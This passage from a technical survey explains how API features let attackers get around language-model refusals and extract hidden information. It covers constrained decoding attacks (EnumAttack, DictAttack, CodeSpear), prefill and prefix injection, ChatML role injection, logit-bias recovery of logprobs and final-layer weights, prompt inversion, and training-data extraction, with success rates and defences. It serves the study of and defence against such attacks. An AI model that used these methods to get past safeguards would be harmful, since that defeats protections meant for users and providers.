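It is less clear that DictAttack depends on constrained decoding. The model has to work out the request from codes, and disguising a request as a puzzle can also work in an ordinary prompt. A test with the word list in the prompt and no schema would separate the effect of the disguise from that of the schema, but the paper doesn't report one for the GPT and Gemini models. The attack requires a capable model. It succeeded on only 24% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 84% for EnumAttack, and the researchers attribute this to the model's difficulty with the codes.

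### Checking a schema for harmful content

A filter that reads the schema can stop EnumAttack, because the request appears there in full. Llama Guard cut the attack's average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9% across five benchmarks and the first three models in the table. A provider that filters prompts could extend the same filter to schemas. However, the paper doesn't measure how often the filter would reject ordinary schemas, which a provider would need to know before using it on every request.

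Checking the schema alone catches almost no DictAttack attempts. Llama Guard flagged only 1.7% of them. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the prompt and the schema together and asked it to look for harmful intent, it flagged 24.2%, which left the attack with a 75.8% success rate on GPT-4o. When they sent the codes in one message and the schema with a later one, the check covered only part of the attack at a time and flagged 5.3%. A check could cover the whole conversation each time, but this would take more computation as the conversation grew.

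Zhang, Li and colleagues reported the attacks to OpenAI and Google in early 2025, but they can't see what either company changed in its systems. DictAttack still worked on GPT-5, which came out later that year, so any changes OpenAI made before that release did not stop it. The maintainers of XGrammar, an open-source library for constrained decoding, acknowledged the problem.

### Grammars that leave no room for prose

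Some services, including Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, and OpenAI, for GPT-5, accept a complete grammar instead of a JSON schema. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026) describes CodeSpear, an attack that uses an ordinary Python grammar. Unlike EnumAttack, CodeSpear needs no fixed strings. The attacker sends a request for malicious code unchanged, and the grammar rules out a normal refusal because "I can't help with that" isn't valid Python.

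A separate model judged the replies in two ways. The harmful rate counts replies with any harmful content, and the matching rate counts only code that does what the request asked. The results below cover 182 requests from RMCBench, a collection of requests for malicious code.

| Model and measure | No grammar | Python grammar | Python grammar without "pass" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, harmful | 32.1% | 55.5% | 70.3% |
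| GPT-5, matching | 26.0% | 44.0% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, harmful | 27.8% | 53.5% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, matching | 26.9% | 39.6% | 44.6% |

With the ordinary Python grammar, both models often wrote "pass", a statement that does nothing, instead of harmful code. The researchers removed the statement from the grammar, and the success rates rose again. An ordinary Python grammar also allows other harmless outputs, such as a program that only prints "Sorry, I can't help with that" or one unrelated to the request. A caller can forbid some of these, but each ban risks removing something that the requested program needs.

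The gains were larger on some open-weight models served by Fireworks AI. On the same requests, the harmful rate for MiniMax-M2.7 rose from 20.3% to 85.5%. The choice of measure matters more on a second collection, MalwareBench, where GPT-5's harmful rate rose from 31.9% to 50.1% but its matching rate rose only from 4.1% to 19.1%. Most of the replies that counted as harmful therefore did not do what the request asked.

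CodeSpear also did better than AttackPrefixTree (APT), an earlier attack that bans refusals one phrase at a time. APT queries the model repeatedly to build a list of forbidden openings. Zhang, Lu and Li measured a harmful rate of 40.1% for APT on GPT-5, only 8 points above the rate without any attack. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* instead calls APT non-functional in practice, because the grammar libraries it names don't support the kind of rule APT needs.

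### How much of prefill structured outputs restore on Claude

Anthropic recommends structured outputs to customers who used prefill. They work better than prefill for its most common use, getting valid JSON. A prefilled brace only makes JSON likely, whereas Anthropic promises in *Structured outputs* that replies will follow the schema, because the API uses constrained decoding.

The replacement gives the caller less control over a reply in ordinary prose. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, the format option accepts only JSON schemas, so a caller can't supply a Python grammar as in CodeSpear. The schemas also can't set a minimum or maximum text length, so a caller can't use a minimum length to force Claude to write a long answer.

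Attackers can probably still use a schema to force fixed strings. Anthropic's *Define tools* shows a weather tool whose temperature unit must be "celsius" or "fahrenheit". A list with only one allowed value would fix the text of that field, as in EnumAttack. This would restore much of what prefill offered, but inside a JSON field instead of at the start of the reply.

Two features of the Claude API may make such an attack harder. First, Anthropic lists refusals as an exception to the schema guarantee, so Claude can still decline when a schema is set. The API then reports "refusal" as the reason the reply ended. Second, customers can't turn off thinking on the newest models, so Claude can consider the request before it starts to fill in the schema, whereas a prefill forced the reply to begin immediately.

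Neither of the papers on grammar attacks tested Claude, so it is unknown how much these features help attackers against it. Zhang, Li and colleagues left Claude out, saying that its API had no constrained decoding based on JSON schemas. Anthropic has since introduced this as a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, under a version label dated 13 November 2025.

The limits that Anthropic and Google Cloud describe are technical and don't concern the meaning of the text in a schema. Anthropic could check that text when its API compiles a new schema into a grammar. The API keeps the grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so a filter wouldn't have to read the schema on every request. But changing a field's description doesn't trigger a new compilation, so a filter that ran only then would miss new text in the descriptions, where DictAttack can hide its word list.

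### Forced tool use and its withdrawal

Forced tool use gave callers another way to control the start of Claude's reply. Claude calls a tool, such as one that looks up the weather, by writing the tool's name and its inputs, called arguments. Normally Claude decides whether to use a tool or answer in text. With forced tool use, the caller could require Claude to call one of the listed tools, or a specific one.

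*Define tools* explains that the API forces a tool call by prefilling the assistant message. Claude then can't write any prose before the call, even if the prompt asks for it. This prevents it from opening with a refusal, but it can still put one in an argument that accepts free text. The caller could limit that too by adding strict tool use, which makes the arguments follow a schema.

Several Claude models that reject prefill from callers still accepted forced tool use, in which the API prefilled the start of a tool call at the caller's request. Anthropic's software wrote that text, and the caller could influence it only slightly. The text probably included the tool's name, which the caller could choose, using up to 64 letters, digits, hyphens and underscores. A name such as "share_pancake_recipe" might work like a very short agreeable opening, but this is a guess from how the feature worked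 and would need testing.

Claude Mythos Preview already rejected forced tool use. Claude Fable 5 accepted it, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, but Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 return an error when a caller requires a tool. Both models launched on 1 September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 also returns an error, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

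Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1* attributes the restriction on forced tool calls to quality, not security. Thinking is always on for these models, and a forced call would skip it. The model would then reason in the tool's arguments, which makes the arguments worse. Older Claude models had the same conflict and rejected forced tool use whenever thinking was on.

Anthropic offers two replacements. Customers can let Claude choose whether to use a tool and turn on strict tool use, so any call it makes follows the schema. Claude can then answer or refuse in text instead. Customers who always need JSON can use structured outputs, which still control the format of the reply but let Claude think first.

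## Recovering hidden probabilities and part of the weights

Callers can also use logit bias to recover token logprobs that the API hides. The groups led by Sitawarin and Hayase did this to score jailbreak prompts. Carlini and colleagues recovered logprobs for whole vocabularies across thousands of prompts, and from these they recovered the last layer of weights of two OpenAI models.

### Comparing a hidden token with a visible one

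In the running example, "Sorry", "Sure" and "Step" have logits of 4, 1 and 0. Suppose a caller can see the logprob of "Sorry" but not that of "Sure". "Sorry" serves as the reference token r. The caller adds a bias B to the hidden token i, which brings it into the list, and reads both logprobs:

yᵣ = zᵣ − L

yᵢ = zᵢ + B − L

Here z is a token's original logit, and L is the number that softmax subtracts from every logit. The caller doesn't know L, but it is the same in both lines, so subtracting one line from the other removes it:

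zᵣ − zᵢ = yᵣ − yᵢ + B

With a bias of 5 on "Sure", the logits become 4, 6 and 0, and L is 6.129. The API returns −2.129 for "Sorry" and −0.129 for "Sure". The gap is therefore −2.129 + 0.129 + 5 = 3, which matches the original logits. (The paper by Carlini and colleagues prints a minus sign before B, which would give −7.)

Once the caller knows the gap for every token, they can use softmax to compute the whole probability distribution. They still can't determine the logits themselves, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

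A list of five logprobs can include the reference token and four hidden tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests for a single prompt. A more elaborate calculation can in theory recover five logits per request. In practice it needed 0.64 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for the simpler method, because it magnified small errors in the logprobs.

Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests further by putting a large bias on one token, which forces the model to repeat it, and a smaller bias on four others, which keeps them in the list. Each position in the reply then acts as a new, slightly longer prompt, so a reply of 20 tokens reveals 80 logits.

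OpenAI's logprobs also varied between identical requests. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta treated this as if several slightly different copies of the model took turns answering. They left the two most likely tokens unbiased and used the difference between their logprobs to identify which copy had replied. Each request can then reveal the hidden probabilities of only three other tokens. With four copies, collecting one full distribution takes about 133,000 requests.

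### Fewer visible logprobs, or none

A provider could show only the likeliest token's logprob and allow only a bias of 0 or −1. The caller can still measure a hidden token t, because lowering its logit makes the top token slightly more likely. If y is the top token's logprob without the bias and y′ its logprob with it, the probability of t is

p = (1 − exp(y − y′)) / (1 − 1/e)

In the example, a bias of −1 on "Sure" raises the logprob of "Sorry" from −0.0659 to −0.0360. From this change, the formula correctly calculates the probability of "Sure" as 0.047. The method works poorly for rare tokens. If a token has a probability of one in a million, the top token's logprob moves by less than a millionth, a change that rounding or ordinary variation can easily hide.

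If the API returns no logprobs, the caller can set the temperature to zero and look for the smallest bias that makes the model output the hidden token. In the example, the model still outputs "Sorry" when "Sure" has a bias of 2.9 but switches to "Sure" at 3.1, so their logprobs differ by about 3. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao et al., 2023) finds this threshold by binary search, which halves the remaining range with each request, so ten requests narrow a range of 100 to about 0.1.

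Finlayson and colleagues estimate that recovering a full distribution to within a millionth this way would take 800,000 requests. That figure seems to come from using a base-10 logarithm instead of base 2. Halving a range of 100 down to a millionth takes 27 steps for each token, or 2.7 million requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

Testing many tokens at once is faster because, when the caller biases a large group of tokens, the reply shows which of them ranked highest, which is more information than whether a single token did. The table compares the main methods in tests by Carlini and colleagues, and each extra bit of precision means half the error.

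| Visible logprobs | Method | Requests per logit | Bits of precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five | Reference token | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| One | Bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| None | Binary search, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| None | Many tokens at once | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Hiding the logprobs increases the number of requests the attack needs per prompt from 25,000 to 370,000, or about 15 times as many. Carlini and colleagues calculate that any method without logprobs needs at least about half as many requests as their best one.

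### How the outputs reveal a model's width

A model's width is the number of values in its hidden state. In a model with a width of 1, the hidden state is a single number, which the final matrix might multiply by 4 for "Sorry", by 1 for "Sure" and by 0 for "Step". A prompt that gives a hidden state of 1 produces the logits 4, 1 and 0, and one that gives a hidden state of 2 produces 8, 2 and 0. Every possible set of logits is a multiple of the first, so they all lie on a single line in three-dimensional space.

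The same limit applies to a real model. Its logits are

z = W · h

where h is the hidden state, with d numbers, and W is the final matrix, with one row for each token and d columns. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of those d columns. All the lists therefore lie in a d-dimensional space, even if each one contains 100,000 numbers. After d independent outputs, every new one is a combination of those already collected. Gaps between logits obey the same limit, so the caller doesn't need the original values.

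To find d, the caller puts the outputs side by side in a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how much the outputs vary along perpendicular directions. With exact numbers, d of them would be above zero. Rounding makes the others slightly above zero, so the caller counts the values before a sudden drop. If an error changed the second output of the toy model to 8.01, 2 and 0, the singular values would be about 9.2 and 0.001, which still indicates a width of one.

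Carlini and colleagues tested the method on six open models. For five of them, they measured a width within one of the true value, including 8,192 for the largest Llama model. For GPT-2 Small they measured 757 instead of 768, which they attribute to the model's hidden states using only 757 dimensions.

### Recovering the last layer up to a linear transformation

The same calculation gives the final matrix. If Q is the matrix of collected outputs, singular value decomposition splits it into three parts:

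Q = U · Σ · Vᵀ

The product U · Σ, restricted to the d large singular values, equals W · G, where G is an unknown d × d matrix. The outputs can't reveal G, because for any invertible G

W · h = (W · G) · (G⁻¹ · h)

In the toy model, doubling the multipliers from 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 and halving the hidden state would leave the logits unchanged. The attacker therefore learns how the tokens' rows relate to one another, but not the coordinates the rest of the model uses.

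This unknown part, G, is small compared with the layer. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536 and a vocabulary of about 101,000 tokens, so its final matrix holds about 156 million numbers, while G holds 2.4 million.

### Results on OpenAI's models

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models as they stood on 1 January 2024, and checked the results. The researchers used the reference-token method.

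| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ada | 1,024 | \$1 | \$4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | \$2 | \$12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | \$2 | \$12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | \$200 | \$2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | Withheld | \$800 | \$8,000 (estimate) |

All five widths were correct. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish the two GPT-3.5 widths, which suggests that it considers them commercially sensitive. According to the paper's text, the layer attack worked on all five models, but according to the results table, the researchers did not run it on the last three, to protect those models' weights.

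The recovered weights for ada and babbage had root-mean-square errors of 0.0005 and 0.0007, measured after the researchers chose the G that best aligned them with the real weights. In their tests on open models, a randomly initialised matrix had an error of about 0.02.

Finlayson and colleagues discovered the method independently and measured a newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in January 2024. From nearly 6,000 outputs, they found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because corrupted outputs can only make a model look wider and widths are often powers of two. The second reason is weak, since babbage-002 is 1,536 wide and some Llama models are 5,120 or 6,656 wide. The researchers also guessed that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, because most known models of width 4,096 do. Neither guess has been publicly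 confirmed.

### Recovering a hidden prompt

A full probability distribution also contains information about the text that produced it. Morris and colleagues found that replacing a single word with a synonym in a Wikipedia passage still changed the next-token probabilities many words later. The changes were mostly in the probabilities of very unlikely tokens, which a short list of logprobs leaves out.

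They used these traces to recover hidden prompts. They collected 2.33 million instructions, computed the next-token distribution that Llama 2 7B produced after each one, and trained a smaller language model to reconstruct the instruction from the distribution. On instructions left out of training, it recovered 27% word for word. Its average BLEU score (overlap with the original text, out of 100) was 59, and its F1 score for matching individual tokens was 78.

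The new method recovered the instructions exactly in 23% of cases on the chat version of Llama 2. None of 20 prompts written to make the chat model reveal its instructions produced an exact copy. On the base version, however, the best of those prompts recovered 36.5% exactly, more than the new method did.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improves on this by using the low-dimensional space. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 4,600 logprobs would carry the same information as all 100,277, if Finlayson's upper estimate of the width is right. Needing fewer logprobs makes it practical to use the distributions at many positions in the reply. On Llama 2 Chat, the new method recovered 51% of the held-out instructions exactly. On a separate set of coding prompts, it recovered 60%, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. On the newer Llama 3 Instruct,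 it recovered 33% of the held-out instructions and 22% of the coding prompts.

These experiments used open models. A customer who writes the whole request already knows the prompt, so the attack matters only when a company adds its own secret instructions to users' requests but still lets users set biases or read logprobs.

### What an attacker gains from one layer

Recovering the final layer doesn't jailbreak the model or give the attacker a working copy of it. In the largest Llama model tested, that layer's matrix holds only about 262 million of 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. The attacker also can't compute the gradients that guide a search for jailbreak suffixes from this layer alone, because those gradients depend on all the layers between the prompt and the output.

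An attacker who knows the layer can calculate the final hidden state for any prompt whose logits are known, though only in the unknown coordinates. The width also gives a rough idea of the model's total size, which may interest competitors.

In a blog post about the attack, the researchers say it probably could not extend to the whole model. The method depends on the last step being a plain matrix multiplication. The earlier layers contain nonlinear operations, and even one makes the argument invalid.

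Determining the unknown matrix G would also take a lot of money and computing time. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last layer, so the hidden states lie on a sphere and the logits lie on a stretched version of it, an ellipsoid. Fitting that ellipsoid would determine G up to a rotation or reflection. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates that the necessary outputs would cost about \$1,056 for babbage-002 and \$150,699 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The computing time for the fit grows with the sixth power of the hidden state's width, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. The paper extrapolates that the fit for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, but warns that this figure is only a rough guide.

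### Defences and what they cost customers

Removing logit bias would stop all the versions described above, but customers use it to block unwanted words and control generated text. Carlini and colleagues suggest offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would preserve some of these uses. The list would probably need a strict length limit. If the returned logprobs reflected the bans, a caller allowed thousands of bans could keep the reference token, ban the other visible tokens and read the next four.

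A milder option is to forbid logit bias and logprobs in the same request. Customers can still use each feature separately, and the researchers estimate that the attack would cost about ten times as much.

Adding enough random noise to the logits would prevent the attack too, but it could make the model's output worse. Noise also makes legitimate measurements less accurate, such as a customer's estimate of how confident the model is in a classification.

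Rate limits are hard to apply. To find a width of d, an attacker needs at least d logits for each prompt, so a provider could cap the number of biased requests per prompt. The cap must not depend on the model's real width, or it would reveal it. An attacker can also spread the requests over many accounts, so the provider would have to pool the request histories of all its customers, which raises privacy concerns.

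Providers can also change the model. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to GPT-2 Small's final matrix and fed them random noise, which made the model look 1,024 wide instead of 768. They kept the added values small enough that the predictions hardly changed. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) also proposes making the width harder for attackers to measure, since they use it to recover the layer. A model with a different kind of output layer could avoid the low-dimensional limit, but the provider would have to train it from scratch.

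### What changed in 2024 and what still works

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combine logprobs with logit bias. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so Claude was not vulnerable.

After OpenAI's change, a bias still affected which token the model wrote but no longer affected the returned logprobs, as a developer noted in the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*. In the running example, the API would now return −0.066 for "Sorry" regardless of the bias on "Sure", and biasing a hidden token would no longer reveal its logprob.

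*Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* says that major models no longer allow the queries behind the attack. This is true only of the version that takes fewer queries. Where logit bias still works, a caller can use binary search to find the smallest bias that makes a hidden token the most likely one, then subtract that bias from the visible logprob of the original top token. In the example, "Sure" needs a bias of 3, so its logprob is −0.066 − 3 = −3.066. OpenAI still offers logit bias on some chat models, and in October 2025 Finlayson and colleagues counted its API among those where a caller can find any token's logprob.

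The remaining route is slow. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, finding the width takes about 4,096 logits for each of 4,096 prompts, or about 62 million requests at 3.7 requests per logit. Recovering the whole layer takes every token's logit for those prompts, or about 1.5 billion requests. If someone published the result, later users would need only about 4,096 logits to reconstruct the full distribution for a new prompt. Finlayson and colleagues therefore doubt that high cost alone offers lasting protection.

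Chen and Gong (2026) show in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* how to use a bias to recover the original logits, whereas logprobs reveal only the gaps between them. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and in the common 32-bit format the spacing between neighbouring values doubles at each power of two.

Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. The gap is 2 in both cases, so the probabilities are identical. The caller adds 2 to the first token's logit and slightly more than 4 to the second's. In exact arithmetic, the second token would win both times. But in the first case, both sums round to 32, and the first token can win the tie. In the second case, the sums are just below 32, where representable numbers are closer together, so rounding doesn't erase the difference and the second token wins. The caller can therefore tell from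 the reply which pair of logits the model started with.

Chen and Gong can find a pair of logits in at most 52 requests by repeating such comparisons, if they know the approximate range. Without knowing the range, they needed an average of 118.5 requests on three widely used server programs, and they recovered the exact values for all 128 test prompts on each. They also recovered the complete final matrix of a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64, again only up to a transformation G.

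The researchers tested open models on their own servers. The method relies on identical requests producing identical logits, which OpenAI's API has not ensured. Subtracting the largest logit from the others before adding the bias removed the leak in their experiments. It also left the model's choice of tokens unchanged under the random biases they tried, so this defence has little effect on customers.

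### Detecting silent changes to a model

Customers can use the same measurements to check whether a provider has changed a model without announcing it. Finlayson and colleagues propose comparing both the logits and the space they lie in. If the logits change but the space doesn't, the provider has probably edited a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. If the space changes too, the final layer has changed, as it does in full fine-tuning. The 2024 restrictions made this check much more expensive, because it needs full distributions.

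Detecting that a model has changed is far easier than recovering its hidden probabilities or weights. The logprob tracking method by Chauvin and colleagues compares average logprobs from a few one-token replies. It needs no logit bias, so it still works on OpenAI's API. They followed 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, with none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints and one on the 14 xAI endpoints. They did find a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service, so the same model can change on one service while staying stable on another.

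No provider confirmed any of these changes. Two declined to give details, and two others did not answer. To avoid false alarms, the researchers flagged only shifts at least 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's usual variation, so a model could have changed without being flagged. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where customers might assume they know exactly what they are getting.

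The ellipsoid can be used to prove where an output came from. Finlayson and colleagues propose that a provider give the ellipsoid's parameters to a trusted third party and keep them secret from everyone else. If a user complained about a harmful reply and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check whether the logprobs lie on the ellipsoid. As far as anyone knows, faking them would require the computationally demanding fit described above. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes using the ranking of tokens by likelihood as the signature instead. This ranking changes completely after any change to the weights.

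Users can't run these checks if a provider stops returning logprobs. In a Google developer forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses this problem for users with only black-box access.

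## Raw completion endpoints

Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of models including ada and babbage, which ran on OpenAI's Completions API, opened in June 2020. Raw completion endpoints like this one add no chat template, so the caller controls everything the model reads.

### What changes without a chat template

A raw completion endpoint continues the caller's text without starting a new assistant turn. The caller can end that text anywhere, including halfway through an answer, so they can always prefill a response. To prevent this, the provider would have to inspect the text.

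The caller doesn't need to ask for anything. To get a pancake recipe, they could send the title "Fluffy pancakes", the heading "Ingredients" and a first line about flour. The most likely continuation is the next ingredient. Without a request, the text looks very different from the conversations in which a model learns to refuse.

If the prompt is only a question, such as "How do I make pancakes?", the model might write a second question instead of an answer, because many web pages list questions one after another. The caller can prevent this by writing the first words of the answer.

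How much protection the missing template removes depends on the model's training:

| Type of model | Examples | Learned to refuse? | Template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | babbage-002, davinci-002 | No | None |
| Instruction-trained model | text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | To some extent | None |
| Chat model | Early GPT-3.5 Turbo on Azure, Claude 2.1 | Yes | The caller writes it |

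A base model has no refusals to get past. The two base models that Qi and colleagues tested answered most harmful requests without any attack. The risk from OpenAI's two base models therefore depends mainly on how capable they are, and both replaced models from the GPT-3 generation.

Instruction-trained models fall in between. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* describes GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct as trained similarly to text-davinci-003, to follow instructions rather than hold a conversation. The best jailbreak evidence on these two models comes from LINT, the attack that forces tokens where a refusal begins. Adding an agreeable opening, which anyone can do on a raw endpoint, doubled LINT's success rate on text-davinci-003.

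### ChatML on Azure

For a time, Microsoft's Azure cloud service let customers use a chat model through a completion endpoint. In March 2023, *Working with GPT-4 and ChatGPT models on Azure (preview)* (Legenzoff, 2023) told customers that GPT-3.5 Turbo also worked with the older Text Completions API if they wrote the chat template themselves.

The template was ChatML (Chat Markup Language), a forerunner of harmony. According to Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, the caller joined the messages into one string, with a special token at the start and end of each, and ended the string with the header of a new assistant message.

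Microsoft told customers to end the text after the assistant header and asked them to validate their own prompts. Its documentation doesn't mention any check on where the text ended. A caller who wrote "Argentina" after the header would presumably have got a true prefill, which OpenAI's chat API does not allow. A test on this endpoint could have shown how GPT-3.5 Turbo responds to a true prefill, which Li and colleagues' results left open.

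Hand-written templates also created a risk for companies that built products on the endpoint. If a company pasted its users' text into the template, a user could type the special tokens, close their own message and start a new one in the system or assistant role. Microsoft recommended blocking these tokens in users' input. OpenAI cited the same risk as an argument for its chat API, which separates users' text from the developer's instructions.

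The Azure endpoint returned an error for requests for logprobs, so an attacker could write the opening of a reply but not use logprobs to guide a search. It also worked only with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and customers could reach GPT-4 only through the chat API. Microsoft postponed the old version's retirement more than once. Legenzoff had announced its deprecation for August 2023, Microsoft later gave August 2024 as the earliest retirement date, and the model left standard deployments in February 2025.

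The restriction to one version may not have held everywhere. zh0903 reported in the GitHub issue *I make completion request to GPT-4__0125-preview and gpt35turbo 0613 successfully* that two later chat models also answered completion requests on Azure. A maintainer of the documentation replied that this would indicate a misconfiguration or a bug. The thread doesn't show whether the models received the raw text or Azure put it into a chat template first.

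### Anthropic's Text Completions API

Anthropic's older API for Claude also took a single string, but it checked the format. The caller marked each turn with a blank line, the word "Human" or "Assistant" and a colon. According to Anthropic's *Legacy API*, the first turn had to be the human's, the last had to be the assistant's, and the prompt had to stay under about 100,000 tokens. A prompt containing only "Hello, world" caused an error. The API fixed small mistakes, such as a space after the final label.

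Callers therefore couldn't send Claude unformatted text, such as half a recipe without a human turn before it. They could probably still prefill the reply, because the prompt had to end with an assistant turn that didn't have to be empty. When Anthropic replaced the string with a list of messages, callers could still prefill by ending the list with an assistant message.

The labels were ordinary text, so the API could not distinguish a label written by a developer from one typed by a user of the developer's product. A list of messages removes this ambiguity because the developer's program puts the user's text in a separate message.

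### Asking for an opening instead of writing it

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early study, shows how much weaker an attack can be when the caller can only ask the model to start its reply a certain way. It tested attacks that used only a chat interface, without changing the system prompt or earlier messages. In one of them, prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a particular agreeable phrase.

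Wei and colleagues explain the attack as a conflict between training objectives. The instruction to begin with a certain phrase is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. Once the model has written the phrase, it works like a prefill and makes a refusal unlikely.

The researchers labelled the replies to 32 harmful requests by hand:

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
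| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Ask for "Hello!" as the opening | 6% | 0% |
| Ask for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Forbid typical refusal words and phrases | 25% | 16% |

The agreeable opening worked on seven requests to GPT-4 and "Hello!" worked on two, so the wording of the fixed opening mattered, not just its presence. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few requests. The last attack resembles a logit bias against refusal words, except that the model can fail to follow the instruction.

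When the caller only asks for an opening, the attack has to succeed twice:

P(success) = P(the model writes the opening) · P(it complies after the opening)

If a model writes the requested phrase 30% of the time and then complies 80% of the time, the attack works on 24% of tries. A caller who writes the phrase directly, through prefill or a raw endpoint, succeeds 80% of the time. Claude v1.3 may have declined to write the phrase, or written it and then refused, so the attack's 0% success rate doesn't show that the model would have resisted a prefill. A year later, prefill alone worked on some requests to Claude 2.0.

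Asking the model for a particular opening, known as prefix injection, worked much better in combination with other instructions. When Wei and colleagues combined it with a ban on refusal phrases and an encoded version of the request, the success rate rose to 56% on GPT-4 and 66% on Claude v1.3.

### Training data from completion and chat endpoints

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared a completion endpoint with a chat endpoint. They looked for memorised training data, not harmful answers. Memorised text can include private information, and its owner may not have agreed to its use.

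OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers collected nine terabytes of text from public datasets, most of it from the web. They counted an output as memorised if it shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with this collection. To choose the threshold, they checked news articles written after the largest datasets were compiled. Apart from quotations, no article shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the collection, so they doubled that number to be safe.

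Researchers sent five-token fragments of Wikipedia to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct through the completion endpoint and let the model continue the text. This doesn't work on a chat endpoint, where the model always starts a new reply, so they had to ask GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat the fragment and continue it. In their example, the model repeated the fragment and then greeted the user instead of continuing it.

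In a second test, they took the 1,000 longest memorised strings they had extracted from the chat model by other means. They gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each string and checked whether it produced those 50 tokens.

| Measure | Completion endpoint (GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct) | Chat endpoint (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of output copied from known text | 0.852% | 0.02% |
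| Last 50 tokens reproduced exactly | 75% | 3.5% |
| Reproduced exactly or nearly so | 84% | 7.5% |

The second test is more informative because it used the same strings for both models. The chat model had produced all of these strings before, so the choice should have favoured it. It had clearly memorised the text but rarely continued it when prompted.

The chat template is only one possible reason. The two models probably also had different fine-tuning, and a chat model may have learned to answer a fragment instead of continuing it. Azure's endpoint for GPT-3.5 Turbo could have helped separate the two explanations, because callers could send text to the same chat model with or without the template. Nasr and colleagues do not report making this comparison.

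Their best-known attack used the chat endpoint and none of the four API options. They asked the chat model to repeat a single word endlessly. After a few hundred repetitions, it often switched to unrelated text, some of it memorised. They collected more than 10,000 different memorised passages for \$200. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained memorised details such as email addresses or phone numbers. The attack worked on only one of the commercial models they tried, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They told OpenAI about it three months before publishing.

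The completion endpoint helped Nasr and colleagues study why a model asked to repeat one word eventually writes something else, because GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct returned token probabilities and the chat model did not. After the instruct model had repeated a one-token word about 250 times, the probability of another repetition fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repetitions. The researchers suspect that a long run of one token acts like the special token that separates documents in the training data, after which a model starts a new text. OpenAI's API doesn't let callers insert that token. If they are right, the repeated-word attack gave them some of the access that a raw endpoint offers directly, by making the chat model write as if no conversation had come before.

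These results also show that completion endpoints are useful for safety testing. A tester who only asked the chat model to continue known strings would have missed more than 90% of what it had memorised, while the same test on the instruct model found most of it.

These results are much weaker evidence about jailbreaks, since failing to continue a text is different from refusing a harmful request. The most useful comparison would be between a closed model's responses to the same harmful requests with and without its chat template, but the studies by Wei's and Nasr's groups and the LINT study don't include it. There is good reason to think that a raw endpoint weakens refusals, but these studies don't measure by how much.

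### Scoring any text with echo

OpenAI's Completions API also had an option called echo, which returned the caller's own text along with the continuation. Combined with logprobs, it gave the logprob of each token the caller had written. Adding these up gives the probability of a whole string:

ln P(string | prompt) = ln P(token 1 | prompt) + ln P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) + …

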